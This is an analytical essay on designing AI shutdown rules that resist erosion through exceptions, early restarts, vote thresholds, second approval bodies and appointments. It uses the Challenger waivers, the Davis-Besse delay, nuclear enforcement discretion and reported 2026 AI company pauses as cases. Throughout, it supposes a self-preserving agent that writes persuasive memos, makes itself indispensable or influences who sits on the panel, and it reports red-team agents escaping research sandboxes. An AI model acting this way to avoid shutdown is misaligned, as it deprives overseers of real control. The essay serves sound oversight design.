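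The company could then add a broad trigger to cover what the precise one misses, such as a requirement to stop the agent whenever the officer can't rule out serious harm. Either trigger should be enough by itself to require shutdown. Suppose the precise trigger catches 70 of every 100 incidents that should lead to shutdown, and the officer uses the broad one to catch half of the remaining 30. Together they catch 85. If the agent persuades the officer never to use the broad trigger, the company still catches 70. But if the rule required both triggers to be met, the agent could also avoid shutdown by persuading the officer that the broad one wasn't met.

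Adding a broad trigger to a precise one can only cause more shutdowns, so it doesn't help when the precise trigger stops a harmless agent. Suppose this happens during an urgent repair. If the company never allows exceptions, an officer who wants to let the repair finish will be tempted to stretch the meaning of "authorised", and that reading could then affect later cases. It would be better for the officer to admit that the trigger has been met and openly ask for an exception.

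## Exceptions and early restarts

An exception leaves the rule in place. If the software agent is allowed to finish repairing a security hole after an admitted break-in, the next break-in will still require a shutdown, at least formally.

The panel can also grant an exception after the agent has stopped. The company's rule keeps the agent off until a review ends. If the review needs two weeks and the panel turns the agent back on after two days, it has waived the last twelve days of the review. An early restart may attract less suspicion than a refusal to stop, because the company can truthfully say that it shut the agent down within 24 hours. But it can defeat the rule just as thoroughly, because the agent is running again before the company has finished reviewing whether it is safe to run.

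### Why exceptions are easy to grant

A panel member who would never vote to weaken the rule may still grant an exception to it, because that requires only a reason to let one agent finish one job.

The harm from stopping is also much easier to see than the risk of carrying on. If the agent stops, the security hole stays open tonight and customers complain tomorrow. If it continues, probably nothing happens. Suppose a shutdown costs £20,000, and letting the agent continue after a break-in carries a 1 in 200 chance of £10 million in damage. The expected damage is £50,000, so the company should stop the agent. But 199 times out of 200, a panel that grants an exception will save £20,000 and see no harm. After ten exceptions, there is still a 95% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the panel will have what looks like good evidence that the rule is too strict.

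All of this can happen without an AI system asking for anything, but an agent could make the problem worse because it can describe in detail what would be lost by stopping it. Without experiments on AI systems, the best evidence on how exceptions accumulate comes from people.

### Six waivers before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle's boosters relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from leaking through their joints. After flight 51-B in 1985, engineers found erosion on the secondary ring in a nozzle joint, which meant the primary ring had failed. In July, NASA placed a launch constraint on flight 51-F and every later flight, so someone had to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint before the shuttle could fly.

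Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed the constraint and regularly waived it, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. By January 1986, six flights in a row had gone ahead under a waiver. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, two of the senior managers responsible for the next launch, did not know about the waivers, the constraint or the reason for it.

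The project recorded its reasons for lifting the constraint in a problem report, which the Rogers Commission examined. One entry explained why the erosion need not delay flight 51-F. The entry cited a leak check at 100 psi, which confirmed that the secondary ring was in place, and a small-scale test in which nozzle rings had survived erosion. Later entries lifted the constraint for five more flights, and a handwritten note on the last page said that the project manager could lift it. These reasons addressed whether a damaged seal would hold, but did not explain why the seals were getting damaged.

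The last entry in the report is dated 23 January 1986. Five days later, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard, as *The Challenger Accident*, part of a NASA history, recounts. The fatal leak began at a joint between two segments of the booster, not at the nozzle joint that had led to the constraint, though both relied on O-rings. Without the waivers, the shuttle would still have stayed on the ground until engineers had resolved the closely related problem in the nozzle joint.

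NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, so each delay clearly set it back. Its safety staff were also in a poor position to object. The Rogers Commission found that the extensive safety programme of the Apollo years had become ineffective by 1986. Aldrich told the commission about five communication or organisational failures that affected the launch decision. The commission traced four of them to faults in the safety programme, including a lack of problem reporting.

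### A later date for Davis-Besse

In 2001, after cracks turned up in tubes passing through the lid of one plant's reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs, which would require a shutdown. They had to do so by 31 December or justify running without an inspection. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refuelling.

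Staff at the regulator, the NRC, had prepared to refuse. They told the commissioners in a memo that they intended to order Davis-Besse to stop producing power by 31 December, and that they would issue the order no sooner than five working days after the memo. An earlier staff draft set conditions for FirstEnergy to return to normal operation, including demonstrating reasonable assurance that the tubes were free of significant defects.

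The staff never issued the order. After long discussions, the two sides agreed on a mid-February shutdown, which began on 16 February 2002, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. On 7 March, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid leaking from the cracked tubes had eaten through 6 inches of steel, down to a lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the back-up safety systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

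The discussion over Davis-Besse went much as a request for an exception might, though it wasn't strictly one, because the NRC had invited operators to argue for running without an inspection and had not yet issued its order. The definite cost of an extra shutdown was weighed against damage that was only a possibility. FirstEnergy asked for 90 more days and got 47. A dispute over a date has a natural compromise in the middle, whether or not that date is safe, so an agent has a reason to ask for more time than it wants.

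The GAO concluded that the NRC's process for allowing the delay lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance specifically on shutdown decisions, so it used its guidance on licence amendments, which it didn't always follow. It first judged that the plant failed several safety factors, but left no clear record of whether or how that judgment changed. It gave no rationale for more than a year. It underestimated the risk, and even that estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. It had also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections and questions. An agent with a good record could benefit from the same kind of trust.

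Hindsight can make the delay look worse than it was. The corrosion had probably developed over several years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same cavity, and no accident happened in the extra 47 days. The stronger criticism is that the NRC measured the risk badly and couldn't later show its reasons for accepting it.

### How small chances add up

Suppose someone asks for an exception to the software company's rule once a month, and each request has a 5% chance of success. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one exception in a year is

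1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

With weekly requests, the chance that the panel grants at least one exception within the year rises to 93%, even though it would turn down nearly every request.

This calculation leaves out precedent. Suppose the first exception raises the chance that the panel grants each later request from 5% to 20%. The chance of at least one exception is still 46%, since precedent has no effect before the first, but the average number of exceptions in a year rises from 0.6 to about 1.0.

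The requests may also not be independent. At one extreme, there is a 5% chance that the panel approves all twelve requests in a year and a 95% chance that it approves none. The average is still 0.6 exceptions a year, but the chance of at least one is only 5%. The shuttle waivers look more like this pattern. Mulloy waived the constraint for all six flights it covered, which would be almost impossible if each waiver had an independent 5% chance.

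### Restarting AI systems in 2026

Two prominent AI restarts in 2026 followed quite different procedures. In the first case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

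Officials said that someone had shown a way round the safeguards, but they did not make public any particular finding about national security. In its reply, Anthropic called the method narrow and already known, and said that other public models could do similar things and that nobody had shown any harm. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. The company began restoring access on 30 June and brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

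The models came back in stages, and only after Anthropic had produced evidence about the problem the government had raised. That is a reasonable way to restart a system. But the evidence concerned one way of bypassing the safeguards, and the government never published its reasons for the order, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix addressed all of those reasons.

In the second case, OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart. It paused training of its most capable models after the agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, and resumed 11 days later. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said the tests had revealed no easy way for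 agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The tests are useful evidence, partly because they found real weaknesses, but they don't rule out a route that agents could exploit with some effort. The testers were also AI agents, so overseers have to consider whether they reported everything they found, though there is no sign that they held anything back.

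An independent check could have helped, but it was incomplete when training resumed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

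OpenAI had restarted more gradually in the summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks, then kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. When OpenAI restored its research systems, it considered each type of work separately, and some types had to change before they could resume. A gradual restart lets overseers learn from a small mistake before they risk a large one, but it can also create a series of decisions that each seem too minor to refuse.

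Controls can also loosen after a restart. OpenAI paused an internal model when problems emerged and later restored limited access with deliberately cautious controls. It then adjusted the controls to reduce unnecessary interruptions, IT Brief New Zealand reports. OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempt to get round them in several weeks of renewed use. That may well justify the adjustment, but a company that had loosened its controls slightly too far would usually also see no serious attempts in the first few weeks.

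Throughout a pause, a company has a reason to end it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. An agent that wanted an early restart would need to do little more than remind its overseers of these concerns.

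The law gives overseers very little help in resisting that pressure. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. Lawmakers may not have addressed that question yet. Perez also used two language models to code reports of AI harm, and they classified about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept as cases in which nobody had stopped the system.

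OpenAI's process also leaves room for discretion. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's judgments on whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company could make such a review compulsory before any restart.

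The company could also write the conditions for restarting into the shutdown rule, much as the NRC's staff did in the order they drafted for Davis-Besse. The rule could keep the software agent off until the company knows how it got into the supplier's server, someone has closed that route, and a person outside the agent's team has tested the repair. Anyone who wanted the agent back sooner would then have to ask openly for an exception. Without such conditions, a switch such as Control Room can stop a model in seconds, but people can still argue about how long it should stay off.

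### When stopping is dangerous

The strongest reason to allow exceptions is that a shutdown can hurt people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers a reactor safest when it is either fully shut down or running at power, and moving between the two can add risk. Stopping a plant during severe weather could also further weaken an already strained electricity grid. If an operator has to act immediately in an emergency to protect the public, it may depart from its licence without asking first.

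In less urgent cases, the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which lets a reactor keep running for a short time when its licence requires a shutdown. This is an exception in the strict sense, because the NRC acknowledges that the operator will violate the licence but does not change it. The table summarises the procedure in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) and a possible version for the software company.

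| Question | Nuclear reactors | The software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The plant's operator | A manager, but not the agent |
| Who decides? | The NRC's regional administrator or a delegate, with headquarters' agreement | Someone outside the team that uses the agent |
| What must the request show? | The operator understands the cause, could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and has offset the added risk | The same, with evidence that the agent did not select |
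| How long does relief last? | The operator must justify more than 72 hours; more than five days should be rare | Up to 24 hours |
| What if there is no decision in time? | The operator follows the licence | The agent stops |
| When is it unavailable? | For planned maintenance, for running beyond a safety limit, or after the NRC has refused a licence change on the same issue for technical reasons | For routine work, or after the panel has refused the same request |

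The operator can ask for an exception by phone, preferably on a recorded line, but must follow up in writing within two working days, even if the NRC refuses. The NRC's staff assess the risk themselves and check what the operator has told them, for instance by inspecting the plant or its records. They can withdraw the exception at any time, and must do so if later information doesn't support it. An exception doesn't protect the operator from penalties for whatever caused the problem.

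The NRC also has a numerical test. Let *F*₀ be the normal yearly frequency of accidents that damage the core, *F*₁ the frequency with the faulty equipment, and *T* the length of the exception in years. To pass, the operator must show that

(*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T* ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

For a three-day exception, the fault can therefore raise the yearly frequency by at most about 6 in 100,000. For five days, the limit falls to under 4 in 100,000, so an operator that asks for more time has to show that the plant is safer. An operator can make a qualitative case instead. No one has a comparably tested model of the risk from an AI agent, and Davis-Besse shows that a poor estimate can make a decision seem better supported than it is, so the software company would do better to copy the time limit than the numerical risk limit.

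The requirement that the operator could not have avoided the problem may be the most useful part for AI. Suppose a hospital depends on the software agent so heavily that stopping it would endanger patients. Refusing an exception could be the worse choice, but the hospital should have kept a back-up, and it will be in the same position at the next incident unless someone makes it arrange one. Without this requirement, an agent that makes itself indispensable, as in Carey and Everitt's loophole, would qualify for an exception every time.

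A better-written rule would also need fewer exceptions. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". The software company could similarly give the agent up to an hour to finish or undo its current step before it stops. That hour would be part of the rule, so nobody would have to argue for it during an incident. Perez adds that the law rarely specifies what counts as a safe state, which leaves room for interpretation unless the company lists the permitted steps.

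### A ban or a narrow procedure

Under a complete ban on exceptions, nobody can grant one, so the agent gains nothing from a good argument. Even a tired officer can give the same answer to every request. For a research run, where stopping mostly wastes time and money, a ban could be worth its occasional mistakes.

A ban on exceptions is harder to defend where a shutdown could injure someone. Overseers would probably break the ban in an emergency, and would then have no procedure to limit what they did. The ban could also lose most of its benefit if people stretched the rule's wording instead, as in the earlier illustrative table. A narrow procedure for exceptions would at least record each time the company didn't follow its rule.

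The procedure would need to combine several conditions, because each is weak alone. The booster project had written reasons for lifting its constraint, but they didn't reach the senior managers. Before an exception begins, the software company should therefore send the reasons to people who can object. Each shuttle waiver covered only one flight, but Mulloy could always issue another.

Having someone else decide would have changed the shuttle case most directly, because the manager responsible for the boosters would have had to convince that person. At Davis-Besse, a separate decider was not enough. The NRC was separate from FirstEnergy and had legal power over it, but it still accepted a delay based on a flawed estimate and incomplete information about the plant. The decider needs independent evidence as well as independence from the team that wants the exception.

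A cap would limit repeated exceptions. If the shuttle programme had allowed only two waivers, the third flight that needed one would have had to wait until engineers solved the problem or senior managers openly changed the constraint. The software company could apply the same rule, with a limit of two exceptions a year. It should count them across all 40 copies of the agent, or each copy could get two.

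The company should also cap requests. If it considered only three a year, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one exception would fall from 46% to 14%. A cap matters more with AI than with reactors. The NRC estimates that a request takes an average of 150 hours of work, which discourages casual ones. An AI agent could draft a similar request in minutes for any employee who wanted to send it, so long forms would do little to limit the number.

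If exceptions are capped at two a year, people may treat them as an allowance to use up, and a genuine emergency could arise after both are gone. The company could reduce the risk in an emergency by exempting from the cap only the extra time an agent needs to stop without hurting anyone. An agent that keeps a hospital's records available could then run until staff had switched to a back-up, but not to finish its other work.

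## Who must agree: supermajorities and separate bodies

A cap limits how often the software company departs from its rule, but someone still has to vote on each exception and amendment. A supermajority requirement means that more than a bare majority must agree, such as seven of the panel's nine members. Multi-party approval requires two or more bodies, such as the panel and a committee chosen by the company's customers, to consent in separate votes.

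A supermajority helps when an argument persuades some members but not most of them, while multi-party approval helps when an argument or an interest sways a whole body. Which of these is more likely depends on whether the members decide separately.

### One memo, nine members

Suppose the software agent writes a memo in favour of exempting break-ins that cause no damage, and the memo has a 30% chance of persuading each member. If the members decide independently, the chance that it persuades at least *k* of them is

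Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.3^*i* × 0.7^(9−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 9,

where C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of nine. This gives 9.9% for five votes and 0.4% for seven. Two extra votes cut the risk by a factor of 23.

But all nine members read the same memo. Correlated persuasion is the tendency of one argument or source to win over several overseers together. Suppose the memo has a one-in-five chance of containing an argument that persuades each member with 90% probability, and otherwise persuades each with 15% probability. Each member's overall chance of being persuaded is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%, so a company that tested its members one at a time would notice no difference. But if the memo persuades one member, the chance that it also persuades another is now 60%.

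| Votes needed | Chance if members are independent | Chance if persuasion is correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 20% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.002% | 8% |

When persuasion is correlated, requiring seven votes instead of five barely reduces the risk, because a strong argument usually wins eight or nine. Even unanimity leaves a risk of 8%, and it lets any one member block a sensible change.

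These numbers are invented, and the persuasion experiments tested people individually, so they don't show how closely a panel's votes would move together. Some correlation seems very likely, because members of a panel share documents, colleagues and often a profession. They also talk to each other, which can help, because a member who finds the log entry that the agent left out can quickly change the other eight members' minds. The company could get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by having members write down a first opinion before they discuss the case.

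Better evidence may help more than requiring extra votes. If an outside check on the facts cut the chance of a misleading but very strong argument from 20% to 10%, the chance of seven votes would fall from 19% to about 9%.

### What makes a second body separate

Now suppose a second body must also approve the amendment, and it does so 20% of the time, whatever the panel decides. The chance that both approve is 0.19 × 0.20, or about 4%.

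The words "whatever the panel decides" are important. If the second body is another panel of nine that reads the same memo and also needs seven votes, the strong argument will usually win both. The chance of approval is then about 0.2 × 0.947² ≈ 18%, where 0.947 is the chance that a strong argument wins at least seven votes on one panel. Doubling the number of voters this way lowers the chance of approval by only about one percentage point.

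The second body needs different information from the first to be a useful separate check. If the panel relies on a summary that the agent wrote, the customers' committee could get the server logs directly from the supplier. It could then compare the summary with the logs to see whether the summary is misleading.

It also needs **no shared contact with the system**. Its members shouldn't receive memos from the agent, use it for their own work or ask it to explain the incident. The same applies to other copies of the model. If two committees that never meet both ask the same model to summarise a long report, they share a source, possibly without knowing it.

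Finally, the second body needs **different stakes** from the panel's. If everyone on both bodies owns shares in the company, a promise of higher revenue appeals to both. The supplier whose server the agent entered has different stakes, but it might refuse every loosening of the rules, however reasonable. The second body therefore shouldn't be one that always loses when the agent runs.

Requiring a supermajority or the agreement of separate bodies doesn't stop a good argument from persuading everyone, and it shouldn't. A second body with its own evidence is useful because true claims will probably convince both bodies more often than false ones will.

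### What constitutions show

Countries have used supermajorities and separate bodies to protect their constitutions for centuries, so political scientists can study whether stricter procedures lead to fewer amendments. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the American states and of about thirty countries. He gave points to each step in an amendment procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, and added them into an index of difficulty. Constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments. Longer constitutions had more, presumably because they contain more details that go out of date.

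Tom Ginsburg and James Melton are more doubtful in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They argue that indices like Lutz's measure difficulty poorly and that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes to amendment whatever the issue, matters more. They estimate this culture from how often a country amended its previous constitution, and find that it predicts later amendments better than the formal procedure does.

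Germany and Japan both require two-thirds majorities in two chambers to amend their constitutions. Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan has never amended the one that took effect in 1947. Japan also requires a referendum, but that can't fully explain the difference, because its parliament has never sent a proposal to the voters.

Countries choose their own procedures, so a strict procedure may partly reflect a public that already dislikes amendments, and no legislature in these studies faced an AI system with a stake in the text. Still, if Ginsburg and Melton are right, a company shouldn't expect a vote threshold in its by-laws to protect the rule on its own. A panel that amends its rule every few months, as Anthropic has with its scaling policy, may come to treat getting seven votes as a formality, while a panel that expects to leave the rule alone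 may need a threshold only slightly above a simple majority.

### Changing the rule about changing the rule

Suppose loosening the shutdown rule takes seven votes, but the company's by-laws set that threshold, and the panel can change the by-laws with five votes. Five members who want to loosen the rule can first vote to lower the threshold to five and then vote to loosen the rule, so the seven-vote requirement delays them by only one meeting.

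The company could protect the by-laws with a third rule, but then someone could change that one. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment procedure cannot authorise a change to itself without contradiction, because the new procedure would get its authority from an old one that it conflicts with. His solution was an unwritten higher rule that requires people to follow the existing procedure until it is used to adopt a replacement, then to follow the replacement, and so on. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber replies that legal systems amend their own amendment rules all the time. In his view, the result is valid because people accept it, even if it cannot be derived logically.

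Denmark, Ross's example, had done this in 1953. Its constitution then required 45% of the whole electorate to vote for any amendment. In 1939 about 92% of those who voted had backed a new constitution, but they made up only 44.5% of the electorate, so it failed. In 1953 another proposal met that requirement with nearly 46% and, among other changes, validly lowered it to 40%.

To show how such systems work, Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns changing the rules. Some rules start as immutable, and players can amend one only after a unanimous vote to make it mutable. The rule that requires unanimity is itself immutable, so players can't remove it without a unanimous vote. The software company can end the regress in the same way, by stating that the seven-vote requirement applies to the sentence that contains it.

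It could go further and make the procedure harder to change than the rest of the rule. In *Amending Constitutional Amendment Rules* (2015), Richard Albert points out that relatively few democracies do this and recommends that more should. In Canada, for example, most major amendments need the consent of seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half the population, but a change to the amending procedure needs the consent of all ten.

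The people who interpret a threshold can weaken it even if it is well drafted. The US Senate's rules require 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most matters, and two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. In November 2013, 52 senators voted to overturn a ruling by the presiding officer, which allowed a simple majority to end debate on most nominations without any change to the text of the rules. In 2017 a different majority extended this to Supreme Court nominations. If five members of the software company's panel can decide what "seven votes" means, the company needs to require the second body's consent for that decision as well.

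The same problem arises one level up, because the company's owners could dissolve the panel, just as Anthropic's founders and shareholders could dissolve its Trust. A company can't fully solve this by writing more rules for itself. It would need a commitment that it can't cancel alone, such as a licence from a regulator or a contract that lets a customer leave if the company loosens the rule.

### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

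The panel doesn't need the same threshold in both directions. It could let four members tighten the rule and require seven to loosen it.

This asymmetry is attractive because an agent that favours its own continued operation pushes to loosen the rules. It also suits cases where failing to stop the agent does lasting damage but stopping it by mistake wastes a week. And it slows the gradual weakening of the rules through small changes that each seem reasonable.

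But a strict threshold for loosening rules also preserves bad ones. Suppose the rule stops the agent for harmless logins, and each member independently has a 70% chance of supporting a sensible correction. The correction would get at least five votes 90% of the time but at least seven only 46% of the time, so a company that requires seven would keep the faulty rule more often than not.

When nobody can amend a faulty rule, people are tempted to get round it. Lutz argued that when a constitution lasts a long time with few formal amendments, it is probably being revised in some other way, most often through interpretation by judges. At the software company, the power to change the rule would in effect pass from the panel to the officer who interprets the word "unauthorised". A high threshold for amendments is therefore risky unless the company also limits interpretations and exceptions.

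Making rules easy to tighten also carries risks. After a frightening incident, four members could impose a rule that stops the agent every week, and removing it would take seven. An agent might benefit from this, because overseers with a rule too strict to follow will get used to granting exceptions. The company could reduce this problem by letting five votes restore the text that was in force before a tightening. An agent could use that route only to get the old rule back. Someone must also decide whether a change tightens or loosens a rule, which isn't always obvious. The safer default is to require seven votes unless the change clearly tightens the rule.

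A uniformly high threshold also favours whatever is already in place. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts the votes that a federal AI law would need after the November 2026 elections, when Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he expects to be very hard unless Congress weakens the bill until it does little. Here the supermajority requirement protects the absence of a rule, although he says four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It doesn't block every measure, and Wiblin sees signs of supermajority support for some, including "kill switches".

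A threshold can also work in the opposite direction, making it harder to stop an AI system than to continue. thezvi relays another of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, that a leaked draft bill it shared with Congress seems to set an enormously high bar for the government to block the development or deployment of an AI system. Under such a law, work would continue by default, and the people who want to stop it would have to win the argument.

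A simple majority plus approval by a separate body may be better than a supermajority alone. For a harmful loosening of the rules, the table uses the correlated numbers and an assumed 20% chance that the separate body approves. For a sensible correction, it uses the independent numbers and an assumed 70% chance.

| Approval needed | Harmful loosening passes | Sensible correction passes |
|---|---|---|
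| Five votes | 20% | 90% |
| Seven votes | 19% | 46% |
| Five votes and the second body | 4% | 63% |

In this illustration, the second body blocks more harmful changes and fewer sensible ones than requiring two extra votes does. This result depends on the second body being able to tell harmful changes from sensible ones. If it read only the agent's memo, it would lose most of this advantage.

### Choosing who votes

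Anyone who chooses the voters can get around a threshold without changing it. Suppose again that the members decide independently, and that a proposal to loosen the rule has a 0.4% chance of getting seven votes. If the chief executive replaces three members with people who will back any loosening, only four of the other six have to agree, and the chance rises to 7%. An agent that can't persuade seven people might do almost as well by persuading the person who appoints them. It could do this without mentioning the shutdown rule, for example by suggesting that the panel needs members with more engineering experience, or by helping to screen the candidates.

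Empty seats can have a similar effect. If the rule requires seven-ninths of the current members and four of the nine seats are vacant, four of the remaining five members are enough, and the chance is about 3%. The company should therefore require seven votes, however many seats are filled.

Sometimes the threat of new appointments is enough to win a body's agreement. In 1911 the British government needed the House of Lords to approve a bill ending the Lords' own veto over most legislation. King George V had agreed to create hundreds of new peers if they refused. They passed the bill by 131 votes to 114.

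An ordinary reorganisation can change who assesses risk at an AI company. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. OpenAI says that the team still exists, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate areas of risk, and Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

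So it would be wrong to state as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that, according to the *Financial Times*, three senior people had recently left: the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam. Neither account gives evidence that OpenAI made these changes to weaken its safety rules, or that an AI system was involved. But a company can reassign this much responsibility without amending its safety policy, and even well-informed outsiders may be unable to agree on what happened.

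The software company could give panel members fixed terms that end in different years, and let different people appoint them. Removing a member early could require a published reason and the second body's consent. Forbidding any change of membership while a proposal to loosen the shutdown rules awaits a vote would also be sensible. These measures make it harder to remove a bad member, but a panel that management can replace at will offers little more protection than management does.

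### Evaluators inside the company

The closest thing to a second body at a leading AI company is a group of outside evaluators who work on its premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give such a team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and the processes that train them are aligned. He committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally, and compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff.

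Bank supervisors have more power than the evaluators in Amodei's proposal. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation at the University of Wyoming, on the comparison. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The evaluators can only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, says that evaluators can make a company face a risk before it decides, but cannot veto the decision.

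The evaluators would therefore have no vote on changes to a shutdown rule. Their main task could even lead them to certify a loosened rule. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check whether a company is following the practices it claims to follow. If the company loosens a practice on Monday, evaluators who check on Tuesday will correctly report that it complies.

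Amodei's later proposal divides power in much the same way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government would have authority to block models it considers unsafe, while the evaluators would have access.

Evaluators can publish their findings. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio,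 a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

These arrangements do fairly well at keeping evaluators from having a stake in the company. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so the problem of appointments applies here too. Hill says that if a company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the evaluators look like an internal compliance department.

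Embedded evaluators do less well at getting information independently of the company. They can see far more than outsiders, but much of it comes from the company's own systems and staff, and some of it from its models. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. This makes the team better informed, but it may also expose its members to the same arguments employees hear. Hill notes that after banking crises, people often accuse supervisors of having been too close to the banks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture also remain off limits, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the laboratories have fully kept their promise of employee-like access.

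Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would get less information that management hadn't approved, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

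A company could make its evaluators a real second body by requiring their consent to any loosening of its shutdown rule. They would need no power beyond this veto, so the company would keep control of its ordinary decisions. They would need protection from dismissal after an unwelcome vote and funding from outside the company, though nobody has settled where that money would come from. If a veto is too much power to give an outside group, the company could at least show the evaluators each proposed loosening before the panel votes and let them publish an objection. The panel could still overrule them, but its members would have read an argument that neither the agent nor its users wrote.

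## Waiting periods and expiry dates

However many people have to approve an amendment, an argument for it only has to convince them until they vote. Waiting periods and expiry clauses are two further defences, which require the argument to stay convincing for longer. A waiting period, or cooling-off period, is a fixed delay between the proposal or approval of a change and the date it takes effect. Under an expiry clause, an amendment lapses on a set date and the earlier rule returns, unless the panel approves the amendment again.

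Suppose the software company's panel votes on 1 March to exempt break-ins that cause no damage. With only a 30-day waiting period, the exemption takes effect on 31 March and stays in force. With only a one-year expiry clause, it takes effect immediately and ends the following March unless the panel renews it. The waiting period gives the company a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect, while the expiry clause limits how long an unnoticed mistake can last.

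### What can change in a month

During a waiting period, the persuasion may wear off, people outside the panel get time to look at the change, and evidence against it may emerge. A company can get any one of these benefits without the others.

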